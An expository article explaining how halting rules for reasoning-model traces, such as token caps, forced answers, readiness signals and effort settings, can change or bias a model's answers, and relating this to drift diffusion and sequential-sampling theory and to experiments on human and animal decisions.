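# How halting rules for test-time reasoning shape what models conclude

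## What a stopping rule is and how it makes a reasoning model answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, and each new token depends on the question and everything written so far. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

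Those tokens improve accuracy on problems with several steps. In *ThinkJev*, Ding, Yang and Liu (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, multiple-choice problems on tasks such as date arithmetic, conditional counting and scheduling. It got 52.3% right when it answered at once and 87.5% after reasoning. Reasoning also takes longer: the smaller Qwen3.5-4B needed about 0.15 seconds for an immediate answer and a median of 30 seconds for a reasoned one. Operators therefore want to end traces early where they can, and every trace has to end eventually. The stopping rule is whatever ends the trace.

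### Where the trace ends and the answer begins

A reasoning model produces its trace and answer as one stream of text with a marker between them. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how Qwen3 models reason between an opening and a closing tag, then reply. Because training has made a reply the likely continuation after the closing tag, software can end the reasoning by inserting that tag, whether or not the model was about to write it. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models instead put reasoning and answer in separate labelled channels, so scoring code has to match the format the model uses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b wrote an analysis channel in all 1,000 test rows, even though reasoning was supposed to be off. The scoring code was written for output without that channel, so it graded the trace and answer together.

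Normally the model writes the marker itself, but it can fail to. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that, on some prompts, never closed the trace and filled their context window (the most text a model can hold at once) with reasoning. Benchmark scores fell close to zero until the evaluators capped the output at 32,000 tokens, a limit they admit was arbitrary. They suspected that the smallest models had received too little reinforcement learning, since larger models in the same families stop much more reliably. If they are right, a model can finish training without learning to stop reliably.

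When the thinking block closes without any text in it, the reply is a direct answer. Qwen3's software gets one by placing an empty block at the start of the model's turn. For example, a model assigning a customer's ticket to one of several queues answers directly if it names the queue right after the empty block. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark that includes decisions about images and video, compared switching thinking off with using the thinking prompt and an empty trace. Neither method uses any reasoning tokens, but the second was 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate for models whose two prompts differ by an extra line or flag.

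### Forcing an answer from an unfinished trace

To force an answer, an operator stops generation partway through the trace, appends the closing marker, usually with a few words of explanation, and takes what the model writes next as its answer.

The explanatory words vary. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, named the technique budget forcing and added either the marker alone or the marker and "Final Answer:". *REChart* (2026), a paper on models that edit charts by writing code, uses "Time is up." *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) uses a sentence in the model's own voice that mentions the user's limited time and continues, "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now". Qwen3 was not trained specifically to answer from half-finished reasoning. According to the report, this ability emerged once the model had learned to reply both with a full trace and with an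 empty one.

A sentence about limited time might itself sway the answer. To test this, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, ran a 1,024-token cap on Qwen3-8B with Qwen's sentence and with the bare marker, asking whether "some" implies "not all". Compared with direct answers, the share of "not all" readings fell by 21.8 points with the sentence and by 24.4 with the marker. The wording made little difference, though the test covered only one model and one kind of question.

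Muennighoff and colleagues print a short trace in which their model, s1-32B, counts how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model goes through the word letter by letter, keeping a running count. It finds an r at the first letter and another at the seventh, then gives the eighth as y, having dropped one of the word's nine letters. It then states that the number is 2. The model was about to write the marker that ends the trace, but the researchers suppressed the marker and appended the word "Wait". The model reread the question, spelled the word out again and counted three. Its answer is therefore 2 if the trace ends after the first count and 3 if it ends after the second.

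Researchers can repeat the procedure throughout a trace. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, split each trace into sentences and fed the model the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, adding the closing marker each time. This showed what the model would have answered if its reasoning had ended after each sentence.

### The four parts of an outside stopping rule

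A rule that acts on the model from outside has to specify more than when to stop the reasoning. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also tests ten methods, divides such a rule into four parts. Let x be the question and r(t) the first t tokens of the trace.

- A checkpoint function S looks at x and r(t) and returns 1 if this is a moment to check, 0 otherwise. It might return 1 at every sentence end.
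- A verifier π computes some measure u of whether the trace so far is enough to answer from.
- A decision function G turns u into stop or continue, often by comparing it with a threshold.
- An intervention τ is the text that closes the trace.

After the model writes a token, S determines whether to check. If it does, π computes u and G returns "continue" or "stop". If G returns "continue", the model writes the next token and the loop repeats. If G returns "stop", the software appends τ, and the model generates its answer from x, r(t) and τ. Three existing rules show how much these components can vary.

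| Rule | When to check | What to measure | When to stop | What to insert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token cap in *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Continuously | Length of the trace | At a length the user sets | A sentence about limited time, with the closing tag |
| Answer consistency, from Liu and Wang | At predicted sentence ends | The forced answer | After k identical answers in a row | The closing tag |
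| Anytime policy, from Ding and colleagues | After 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | Probability of the likeliest option, adjusted to match observed accuracy | When that probability reaches a threshold | Qwen's early-stop sentence |

Liu and Wang's rule generates a provisional answer at every check, which takes little computation when the answer is a number but a lot when it is a computer program. The text inserted to force an answer can also fail to stop the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers for signs of continued reasoning, such as reappearing tags or words like "wait" and "hmm", and found them after nearly half of the earliest forced stops in Qwen3.5-4B but almost never in gpt-oss-20b. This kind of search will sometimes misclassify an answer. Still, if a model keeps deriving equations in its forced answer, the answer comes partly from a longer trace than the rule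 meant to allow.

### Caps, readiness rules and learned halting

A token cap sets the maximum length of a reasoning trace in advance, regardless of its content. It is appealing because it is predictable. The operator knows the longest trace that can occur, and every question gets the same allowance whether it needs it or not.

Readiness-based rules are meant to use the allowance better by ending the trace when some signal suggests that the model could already answer, for instance when successive forced answers agree or one option has become very probable. It is hard to find a signal that carries over from one model and task to another, and no method in Nguyen and colleagues' tests was best in every setting.

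With learned halting, a model learns during training when to stop reasoning, and it usually does so by writing its own closing marker. Current commercial models also learn whether to reason at all. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that its Claude models may answer a simple factual question with no reasoning and work at length on a hard one in the same conversation. Developers can also train models to reason less. Ding and colleagues list several methods for this, including When2Think, which uses reinforcement learning with an efficiency bonus that takes difficulty into account.

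The learned part can also sit in a separate module. Liu and Wang trained a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input after each sentence and outputs a probability of stopping. This method belongs to both families, since it learns when to halt but also fits the four-part description. For the training labels, Liu and Wang found the first sentence at which the forced answer matched the model's final answer and kept matching it from then on. They marked that sentence and all later ones as stopping points. They didn't use an answer key, so the module learned to recognise when an answer had settled, whether or not it was correct.

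### Why an effort setting is something else

Commercial services mostly offer developers an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. For Claude, the service writes the effort level into the prompt, so a low-effort trace starts from different text than a high-effort one and can diverge from it at the first word.

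A cap that the model cannot see cuts its reasoning short without changing the steps before the cut. In *S1Arena-MM*, for example, runs under different caps differ only in where the software cuts the same sample. Ding and colleagues therefore sample one trace and read off the model's answer after 128 tokens, after 256 and so on, which gives them the answer under every cap from a single run. This method cannot recover a low-effort answer from a high-effort trace.

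The labels on these controls don't reliably indicate what the controls do. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, converts the effort setting into a token budget for models that need one. According to the documentation for Inspect, an evaluation tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), low effort becomes a fifth of the request's output limit and high effort four-fifths, within fixed bounds. With an output limit of 20,000 tokens, "low" therefore means a budget of 4,000 tokens for reasoning.

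In a middle case, the model is told its budget. A prompt in *HRBench* (2026) instructs the open-weight model Seed-OSS to note, during the trace, how many tokens it has used and how many remain. Such a limit can change the reasoning long before the model reaches it. But announcing a budget may also have no effect. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, did not keep to token budgets given in its prompt.

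The hard output limits that OpenAI and Anthropic provide are cruder than a token cap in the sense used here. They count the trace and the answer together, and generation ends when the limit is reached. No step closes the trace and asks for a reply, so the fourth part in Nguyen and colleagues' terms is missing. OpenAI warns that a developer can pay for the reasoning and receive no visible text, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

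All this limits what outsiders can study. OpenAI does not show developers the reasoning tokens, and both its GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to turn reasoning off. An experimenter can raise or lower the effort setting on such models, but needs open weights to cut a trace at the 500th token.

### Changing an answer or only hurrying it

Suppose a rule ends a reasoning trace after t tokens. Let y(t) be the answer the model is then forced to give, and let y(full) be the answer it would have given had it continued from the same t tokens until it stopped on its own. If the two match, the rule only made the model give the same answer sooner; otherwise, the rule changed the answer.

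Kou and colleagues call one kind of change "entertain-then-cancel". The answer forced early in the trace is "not all", and the final answer is the literal reading, on which "some" leaves room for "all". The raspberry trace gives two answers but is not a case of change by this definition. The model was about to finish at 2 by itself, so closing the trace there altered nothing, and it changed its answer to 3 only after the researchers added "Wait". Liu and Wang give a longer example of an answer that was coming anyway, a word problem in which Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree. He sells seven lemons a year at $1.50 each, spends $3 a year on upkeep, and wants to know how many years will pass before he starts earning money. The model works out a yearly gain of $7.50 and divides 90 by 7.5 to get 12. Liu and Wang's trained module closed the trace at that point, and the model answered 12 with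 a total output of 238 tokens. Without the module, the model double-checked its sums and gave the same answer in 439 tokens, so stopping early saved almost half the tokens. Neither the early stop nor the double-checking corrected the model's mistake. Carlos has only broken even after twelve years, so he starts earning in the thirteenth.

A single trace is weak evidence, because models usually pick tokens with some randomness and the same unfinished trace can yield different answers on different runs. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues drew eight answers at each of their randomly chosen cuts. Strictly, the comparison is between how often each answer appears when the trace closes at t and how often it appears when the model continues from t to the end.

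A stopping rule may change many answers without favouring any of them. It introduces bias if the changes consistently favour one kind of answer, most obviously the direct answer or the default answer. The direct answer is the model's first leaning on that particular question. The default answer is the option the model favours across many questions when it has little basis for choosing, such as the first one listed, regardless of its content.

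The two can coincide on any one question, which makes them hard to tell apart. Ding and colleagues correct for positional bias by rotating the options until each has appeared under every letter once, then averaging each option's log-probabilities. This removes the advantage of an option that won only because of its position.

Stopping early need not lead back to either. In everyday speech, "Some boys play" suggests that not all of them do, though the sentence is literally true even if they all play. Compared with its direct answers, Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading 37.2 percentage points more often when Kou and colleagues stopped it after 128 tokens, and 28.2 points less often with full reasoning. (They call the direct reading the "default", which is not how the word is used here.) The short trace left the model further from its eventual conclusion than no trace did, which comparing only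 direct and finished answers would have missed.

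## How decision thresholds turn an initial leaning into a choice

When a stopping rule ends a trace early, the answer may still reflect what the model favoured before it began to reason. The strength of this influence depends on how far the reasoning had progressed and whether the initial preference also affected the reasoning. Statisticians and psychologists already have a theory of this, developed for factory inspection and for choices by people and animals. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which compares people with reasoning models, starts from the theory's central distinction between the evidence gathered so far and the rule for when to stop gathering it.

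The theory describes a choice between two options, based on evidence that arrives in small, noisy, independent pieces. The steps in a reasoning trace are not fully independent, since each depends on the earlier ones. So the theory predicts the direction of a bias more reliably than its size in any particular model.

### Adding up evidence until there is enough

*Counting on Thinking* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simple game. A language model sees up to 20 letters, one at a time, and has to decide which of two signal letters is more frequent. One appears about 55% of the time and the other about 45%. After each letter, the model can reply WAIT to see another or name its choice and end the game. At the 20th letter, it has to choose.

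We will call the two letters K and M. A K is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as likely to appear when K is the common letter as when M is. This is the observation's likelihood ratio. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add. Each K adds log 1.22, about 0.2, to a running total, and each M subtracts the same amount. If K and M were equally likely to be the common letter at the start, the total is the log odds in favour of K.

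Wald (1945) set out the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The test keeps taking observations until the total crosses one of two fixed thresholds, then picks the option on that side. The thresholds depend on the error rates the decision-maker will tolerate. Let α be the tolerated chance of choosing K when M is the common letter, and β the tolerated chance of choosing M when K is the common letter. The upper threshold is log((1 − β)/α) and the lower one is log(β/(1 − α)). Both are approximations, because the last observation usually carries the total slightly past the threshold.

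With both error rates set at 5%, the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94. Each letter moves the total by 0.2, so the test stops when one letter leads the other by 15. That takes about 136 letters on average, but the game allows only 20. A player who counts all 20 perfectly and names the more frequent letter will be right about 67% of the time.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates as the test needs fewer observations on average. The test's stopping rule also doesn't depend on how long it has been running. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a financial adviser who watches an asset's price go up or down and decides whether to recommend buying it. If the adviser stops at three more ups than downs, that threshold is the same after ten observations as after a hundred. In the letter game,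 a lead of three makes the leading letter 65% likely to be the common one, whether the lead comes after three letters or after nineteen.

### The drift diffusion model

If the observations become smaller and more frequent, the running total turns from a staircase into a continuous, jittery line. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, show that Wald's test then becomes the drift diffusion model. In a short time dt the total X changes by

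dX = v dt + dW

where v is the drift, the average strength of the evidence, and dW is random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time. Positive values here mean evidence for the correct answer. The decision-maker starts at x, chooses correctly on reaching the threshold at +a and wrongly on reaching the one at −a.

A drift of 0.1 describes the letter game almost exactly, because the common letter's lead grows by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 per letter on average, with a variance close to 1. One unit of time is therefore one letter, and a is the lead at which the player stops. Each unit of X changes the log odds by 2v, or 0.2, as each letter did before.

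The chance of reaching the correct threshold is

P = (1 − exp(−2v(x + a))) / (1 − exp(−4va))

The likelihood ratio in favour of the wrong answer is exp(−2vX), and its average stays constant as evidence comes in. Its starting value therefore equals its average value at the stop: exp(−2vx) = P exp(−2va) + (1 − P) exp(2va). Solving for P gives the formula.

For a decision-maker with no initial leaning, x is 0 and P simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−2va)). With v = 0.1, accuracy is about 60% at a = 2 and 88% at a = 10. The average time to decide, which Bogacz and colleagues give as (a/v) tanh(va), rises about 19-fold, from about 4 to 76.

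### A leaning at the start

Starting at −1 is equivalent to having seen one letter for the wrong side before the game began. This lowers the initial probability of the correct answer only from 50% to 45%. With a = 2, however, accuracy falls from 60% to 33%, because the wrong threshold is one unit away and the correct one is three. With a = 10, the distances are nine and eleven, and accuracy falls only from 88% to 85%. This is a starting-point bias, and a higher threshold removes most of it.

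A leaning towards the correct answer helps in the same way. Starting at +1 gives 82% accuracy at the low threshold and 91% at the high one. If a decision-maker leans the right way on half of all questions and the wrong way on the rest, its overall accuracy at a = 2 is 57%, not much below the 60% it would have with no leaning. Overall accuracy can therefore change little even when the leaning has a large effect on individual answers. It also doesn't show which option is chosen more often. If the leaning is always towards the same option, and that option is correct half the time, the decision-maker picks it on 75% of questions.

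Unequal thresholds have the same effect as a shifted start. Suppose a player starts at 0 but needs a lead of three to give the correct answer and a lead of only one to give the wrong one. The distances are again three and one, so the choices and decision times are the same as with thresholds at ±2 and a start at −1. In general, thresholds at +b and −c with a start at 0 match thresholds at ±(b + c)/2 with a start at (c − b)/2. An observer who sees only choices and times cannot tell whether the player expects the default answer to be correct or is willing to accept it on less evidence.

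Such willingness can be sensible. If wrongly choosing K is much worse than wrongly choosing M, a decision-maker might accept a 1% chance of wrongly choosing K and a 10% chance of wrongly choosing M. Wald's formulas then put the thresholds at +4.50 for K and −2.29 for M, so K needs about twice as much evidence. M is therefore the default answer, even if the decision-maker initially thinks both are equally likely.

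### A push in how evidence is read

A drift bias acts throughout the decision. Suppose the evidence favours the correct answer with a drift of 0.1, but the decision-maker adds a constant bias of −0.15 to every piece. The net drift is −0.05, so the total moves toward the wrong threshold on average. Accuracy falls from 45% at a = 2 to 27% at a = 10, because a higher threshold makes the decision-maker gather more evidence and misread all of it in the same direction.

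Overall accuracy can be misleading here too. On questions where the favoured option is correct, the evidence and the push both favour it, and raising the threshold increases accuracy from 73% to more than 99%. If the favoured option is correct half the time, overall accuracy therefore rises from 59% to 63%, but the share of decisions that go to the favoured option also rises, from 64% to 86%. Reporting only the gain in accuracy would make the longer deliberation look like an improvement.

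The push does this kind of damage only when it outweighs the evidence. With a push of −0.05, the net drift is still positive, and accuracy on the questions where the push points the wrong way rises from 55% to 73% as a goes from 2 to 10. The accuracy lost to the bias, compared with an unbiased decision-maker, still grows from 5 percentage points to 15 over that range. The loss peaks at about a = 11 and then shrinks, as enough evidence eventually overcomes a weak push. Drift bias therefore always grows with deliberation in the total, where the push keeps accumulating, but its effect on accuracy does not always grow.

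Decision times help to tell the two biases apart. A shifted start matters most in fast choices, before much evidence has come in, while a drift bias also affects slow ones. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* (Urai, de Gee and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to study why people tend to repeat or avoid their previous choice in tasks such as judging which way dots are moving. The study fitted drift diffusion models to six experiments. Choices were biased at all speeds, including in the slowest fifth of responses, and only models with a drift bias could reproduce this pattern. How often each person repeated their choices tracked the size of their drift bias but not the shift in their starting point, although earlier accounts had assumed a shifted start. A preference that exists before a decision starts can evidently affect the choice by changing how people interpret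 the evidence.

The result that more evidence removes the effect of a shifted start also depends on the total being a plain sum. One alternative, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model, adds a term that depends on the current total: dX = (λX + v) dt + dW. When λ is positive, this term pushes the total further towards the side it is already on, so early evidence counts for more than late evidence. Suppose v = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, and the choice is whichever side the total is on after a given time. As that time increases, accuracy levels off at 67% without an initial leaning. With a start at −1, it rises towards 50% but never exceeds it. If a reasoning model builds on its own early statements in this way, a starting-point bias could survive a very long trace.

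### When a deadline forces the choice

A token cap works differently from a threshold on evidence, because it ends the reasoning at a set time whatever the total is. Zhang (2012), in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*, describes the standard rule for such decisions: at the deadline T, choose the option on whose side the total lies. By then the total has an average of x + vT and a standard deviation of √T, so the chance of a correct choice is

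P = Φ((x + vT)/√T)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value.

In this formula, the bias in the starting point contributes x/√T, which shrinks as the deadline T gets later, while a constant push of size b contributes b√T, which grows. The accuracies below are for v = 0.1.

| | Threshold a = 2 | Threshold a = 10 | Deadline T = 4 | Deadline T = 100 |
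|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 60% | 88% | 58% | 84% |
| Start at −1 | 33% | 85% | 38% | 82% |
| Push of −0.15 | 45% | 27% | 46% | 31% |

If the process starts at −1, the evidence needs ten units of time to cancel the leaning on average. A deadline before that gives the wrong answer more often than not, and a deadline at time zero always gives the answer the decision-maker leaned towards.

Deadlines also take longer than thresholds to reach the same accuracy. To match the 88% accuracy of the threshold at a = 10, an unbiased decision-maker needs a deadline of about 139, while the threshold takes 76 on average. The threshold stops early on questions where the evidence happens to point clearly one way and continues longer on the others. This is the theoretical case for readiness rules that stop a model once its answer becomes probable enough, provided that the signal they use tracks the evidence.

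Unequal thresholds and a shifted start are indistinguishable when the decision-maker stops by itself, but an experimenter can tell which is responsible by imposing a deadline early enough that the total has not reached either threshold. If the choice then depends only on which side of zero the total is on, the thresholds don't affect it, but a shifted start still has its full effect.

A token cap usually combines both kinds of stop. The model finishes many questions on its own, and the cap stops the rest. In the theory, a question reaches the deadline only if the total evidence is still between the two thresholds, so the forced answers come from the least settled cases. They will be less accurate than answers to an unselected set of questions stopped at the same time.

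### Thresholds that fall over time

A fixed threshold is best when every question is equally hard and the decision-maker knows how hard. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) worked out what changes when difficulty is unknown. Their decision-maker has to pick the better of two items and incurs a constant penalty per unit of time. If it knows how much better one item is than the other, an evidence total near zero after a long wait can only be bad luck, and the decision-maker is no closer to knowing which item is better than when it started. If it doesn't know the size of the difference, the same total suggests that the items are nearly equal. More evidence is then unlikely to change much, and picking the wrong item does little harm, so it makes sense to stop.

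Suppose half of all questions have a drift of 0.1 towards one option or the other, and the other half have no drift, so no amount of evidence will help. If the total is at zero after 100 units of time, the probability that the question has no drift has risen from 50% to 62%. If the total is at zero after 400 units, the probability is 88%.

Fudenberg and colleagues proved that in their model the best threshold on the total falls to zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t. They also gave a close approximation to the whole curve. With a time cost of 0.05 and the two other parameters (the noise, and the initial uncertainty about each item's value) set to 1, the approximate threshold is 10/(1 + t), which falls from 10 at the start to 5 after one unit of time and 1 after nine.

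Unknown difficulty doesn't always make the best threshold fall over time. Malhotra and colleagues computed the best policy for someone who makes many decisions in a row and wants the most reward per unit of time. The best thresholds fell when some questions were very hard and fell to zero when some were hopeless, but they stayed level or rose when the questions were a mixture of easy and medium. An approaching deadline is another reason for thresholds to fall, since a high threshold is useless if time will run out before the total can reach it.

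Psychologists often describe the same behaviour as urgency, a signal that grows with time and amplifies the evidence. If the decision-maker multiplies its total by 1 + kt and compares the result with a fixed threshold a, it stops when the total itself reaches a/(1 + kt), which falls over time. Smith and Ratcliff (2025), in *Time-Varying Diffusion Models*, show that a model with a linear urgency signal is mathematically equivalent to one whose thresholds fall along a hyperbola, the shape of the approximation above. Urgency leads to default answers by making the decision-maker choose before the evidence has outweighed the initial leaning. The signal doesn't itself favour the default, because multiplying a total by a positive number never changes its sign. Krajbich (2026), in the encyclopedia article *The Drift Diffusion Model*, reports that researchers still dispute whether people's thresholds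 really fall.

The shape of the threshold also affects how accuracy varies with decision time. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for an unbiased decision-maker and a given strength of evidence, early and late choices are equally accurate when the threshold is constant, but late choices are less accurate when it falls. When an outside deadline determines the stopping time instead, more time means more accuracy. If a model's longest traces end in the most errors, this is therefore weak evidence that the additional reasoning did harm, because a falling threshold would produce the same pattern even if every step of reasoning made the answer more likely to be right.

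### When it is rational to lean on a default

Starting from a neutral position is not always best. If one option is correct more often than the other, a decision-maker should use that fact, and the theory says exactly how. The best starting log odds are the log odds that the option is correct before any evidence comes in. Since one unit of X is worth 2v in log odds, an option with prior probability p calls for a start of

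x = (1/2v) log(p/(1 − p))

towards that option. Bogacz and colleagues show that this start is the best one both with thresholds and with a deadline. It lies further out when the evidence is weaker, because each unit of weak evidence should do less to change a decision-maker's mind.

Suppose a default answer is correct on 70% of questions and v = 0.1. The best starting point is then 4.2 units towards the default. A threshold of 2 requires only 60% confidence, which the default already exceeds, so the right policy is to give the default without looking at any evidence. With a threshold of 10, the decision-maker does look at evidence. Its accuracy is 88%, the same as from a neutral start when both options are equally likely, but the leaning reduces the average decision time from 76 units to 59.

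A wrong prior reduces accuracy. Suppose the decision-maker starts with the same leaning, but the default is correct on only 30% of questions, perhaps because the questions a model now gets differ from those it was trained on. At the low threshold, the decision-maker still gives the default every time, so accuracy is 30%. At the high threshold, accuracy is 78% because the additional evidence corrects most, but not all, of the errors caused by the wrong prior.

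The formula assumes that the decision-maker can choose its threshold as well as its start. If the threshold is fixed and only errors matter, the best start is half as far from the midpoint. In the 70% example with a = 10, using that start raises accuracy from 88% to 89% and the average time from 59 to 70. Drift bias is also not always a mistake. When difficulty varies, a long wait without a clear result suggests that the evidence is weak, so the prior should count for more. A decision-maker that gives its prior more weight as time passes will appear to have a drift bias. Bogacz and colleagues report that the best policy for questions of mixed difficulty adjusts the drift as well as the start. An observer therefore needs to know how often the default is correct among the slow, hard questions before calling a drift bias an error.

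The best threshold depends as much on the penalty for time as on the prior. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and both options are equally likely. If each unit of time deducts 0.01 points, the low threshold (a = 2), which stops at 60% confidence, averages 0.56 points after the time penalty, and the high one (a = 10) averages only 0.12. If each unit deducts 0.001 points, the low threshold averages 0.59 and the high one 0.80. The two break even at a penalty of about 0.004 points per unit of time, so the low threshold is better above that level and the high one is better below it.

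It is hard to show from behaviour alone that a decision-maker stops too early, because a threshold that looks too low may be optimal if delay is harmful enough. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that, when a decision-maker can stop only at a finite set of times, any finite threshold curve is optimal under some schedule of penalties for delay. A critic therefore has to establish how much delay harms the person who needs the answer, and compare that with the penalty built into the stopping rule, for instance through a length penalty during training. If the built-in penalty is 0.01 and the true one is 0.001, the rule will use the low threshold, and the user will get answers that are right 60% of the time when 88% would have been worth the wait.

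## Experiments on deadlines and evidence weighting in people, animals and language models

In the theory, a decision ends at either a threshold or a deadline. In an experiment it can be hard to tell which, because a subject who has to watch until a deadline may decide earlier and then wait. The same problem arises with a token cap. If a model is still writing when it reaches the cap, its answer may have been fixed long before.

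### Monkeys that decided before the display ended

Much of the evidence on human and animal decisions comes from the moving-dots task. The subject watches a patch of dots in which some drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and reports the direction of the drift. The percentage that drift together is called the coherence. In *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008) trained two rhesus monkeys to answer with an eye movement, for a sip of liquid, at coherences from 0% (where there is no right answer) to 51.2%. A computer varied how long the dots stayed visible, between 80 and 1,500 milliseconds, so that the monkeys could hardly anticipate the end.

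If a monkey added up all the evidence it saw, its sensitivity would grow with the square root of viewing time, so looking four times as long would halve the coherence it needed to reach a given accuracy. The monkeys roughly matched this prediction up to about 420 milliseconds, but gained less from looking longer after that.

Researchers had usually attributed such shortfalls to a leaky memory, in which older evidence fades. Kiani and colleagues proposed instead that the monkeys reached a threshold, committed to an answer and ignored the rest of the display. On long trials, a leak would make the choice depend mostly on what the monkey saw last, whereas early commitment would make it depend mostly on what it saw first. The researchers tested this on 1,811 trials that lasted more than 700 milliseconds at 0% coherence, where the dots move randomly but briefly favour one side by chance. These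 fluctuations differed between trials that ended in leftward and rightward choices, but mainly early in the display.

The researchers then created such fluctuations on purpose. In 18,017 trials with one monkey, they raised or lowered the coherence by 3.2 percentage points for 200 milliseconds at a random moment. On average, this pulse swayed the choice as much as a 1.3-point change lasting the whole trial. But in trials of 700 milliseconds or more, the half of the pulses that came later had no measurable effect.

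A hard threshold can explain these results, but a leak cannot. A total that reinforces itself, like the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with a positive λ, can also explain them, because it too gives early evidence the most weight. Kiani and colleagues allow for an implicit commitment of this kind. With either a threshold or a self-reinforcing total, the choice uses less evidence than the length of the viewing period suggests.

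More time does help when people have very little of it. *Between-subjects speed-accuracy trade-off for a random dot motion task* divided 400 people into eleven groups with different deadlines, mostly averaging between 200 milliseconds and 2.5 seconds. The longer the deadline, the more accurate people were on the trials they answered.

### Do thresholds fall as time passes?

If subjects stop at a threshold of evidence, that threshold may stay level or fall during a decision. The slowest responses show the difference most clearly. With a level threshold and weak evidence, some decisions take extremely long, which gives the distribution of response times a long tail. A falling threshold shortens that tail. However, a model with a falling threshold has more adjustable parameters, so it can fit many data sets better even when the threshold is level. A fair comparison has to penalise it for this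 flexibility.

Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015) made such a comparison in *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making*, using data from people and monkeys in three kinds of task. The level threshold did better overall. But Boehm, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) explain in *Of monkeys and men*, a review of the dispute, that falling thresholds did better when subjects had practised the task extensively or when the procedure delayed the reward for a correct choice. Laboratory monkeys often train for months, so a threshold that falls in monkeys may not fall in a student who does the task for an hour.

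The review also describes conflicting results about whether early evidence affects decisions. Cisek and colleagues showed people coins jumping from a central pool to the left or right, and asked which side was collecting more. Early evidence for one side did not affect how long people took, and Thura and colleagues found the same. This would make sense if people acted mostly on recent evidence, amplified by growing urgency. But Winkel and colleagues found that early evidence did influence decisions, and other experiments have found that some people give early evidence more weight than late evidence. The review adds that many of the studies favouring falling thresholds explain them as a way to earn more reward per unit of time, but few varied the rewards to test this.

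Theory predicts that thresholds should fall when some questions are very hard and the decision-maker doesn't know which. Experiments have also given this prediction little support. Voskuilen and colleagues mixed easy and hard questions about numbers of objects and directions of motion, and thresholds did not reliably fall. Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues suggest a reason in *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria* (2019). They calculated that, when waiting for more evidence reduces the reward, the best level threshold earns about as much as the best changing one in most of the settings they tried. Someone who keeps a level threshold therefore loses little reward and has little incentive to learn a better rule.

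Deadlines have had a clearer effect. *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect* (Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen, 2020) compared deadlines with instructions to hurry. Twenty-four people judged moving dots and then which of two circles flashed more often, and another 24 did a version of the flashing task. The instructions stressed speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. Separately, some blocks had a deadline of 1.35 seconds, after which the display disappeared and no answer counted. Few people missed this deadline in the first flashing experiment, so the second added one of 0.683 seconds.

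Speed instructions and deadlines both made people respond faster. In the fitted models, instructions changed the height of the threshold, while deadlines changed how quickly it fell. In the speed blocks, the probability of seeing the word "Faster!" rose smoothly with response time, so that no particular moment became an unofficial deadline. Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, also found that urgency grew during a single decision when people faced deadlines, and linked it to a general amplification of neural activity.

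*Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* points out that when the amount of evidence required for a decision falls over time, the slowest decisions rest on the least evidence. People accept this because they know the deadline is coming. In the study by Katsimpokis and colleagues, participants read that "strict deadlines will apply" and received a message whenever they missed one. A model that cannot see its token cap gets no such warning, so the cap should not lead it to settle for less evidence unless training has already taught it to hurry.

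### When one answer pays more

An experimenter can create a default answer by paying more for one option than for the other. A person with no evidence should then choose the option that pays more, and should need strong enough evidence to choose the other.

Gao, Tortell and McClelland (2011), in *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, tested how time pressure affects people's reliance on a default. Participants learned what each answer would pay before they saw the stimulus. They had to respond as soon as a signal came, and the researchers varied its timing. People strongly favoured the higher-paying answer when the signal came early. With later signals, they could tell the stimuli apart better, and this bias shrank before levelling off.

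A starting-point bias should produce this pattern, and much of it may be rational. Suppose the two answers are equally likely beforehand to be correct, one pays twice as much, and the evidence has a drift of 0.1, as in the earlier examples. Someone who wants to earn the most on average should then choose the better-paid answer unless the evidence makes the other more than twice as likely. Following this rule, they would pick the better-paid answer 96% of the time at a deadline of 4, but only 58% of the time at a deadline of 100. A stopping rule that makes default answers more common is therefore not necessarily flawed if the default is worth more. But an option that a model favours because it is listed first is not worth more, so the same shift towards it would only produce errors.

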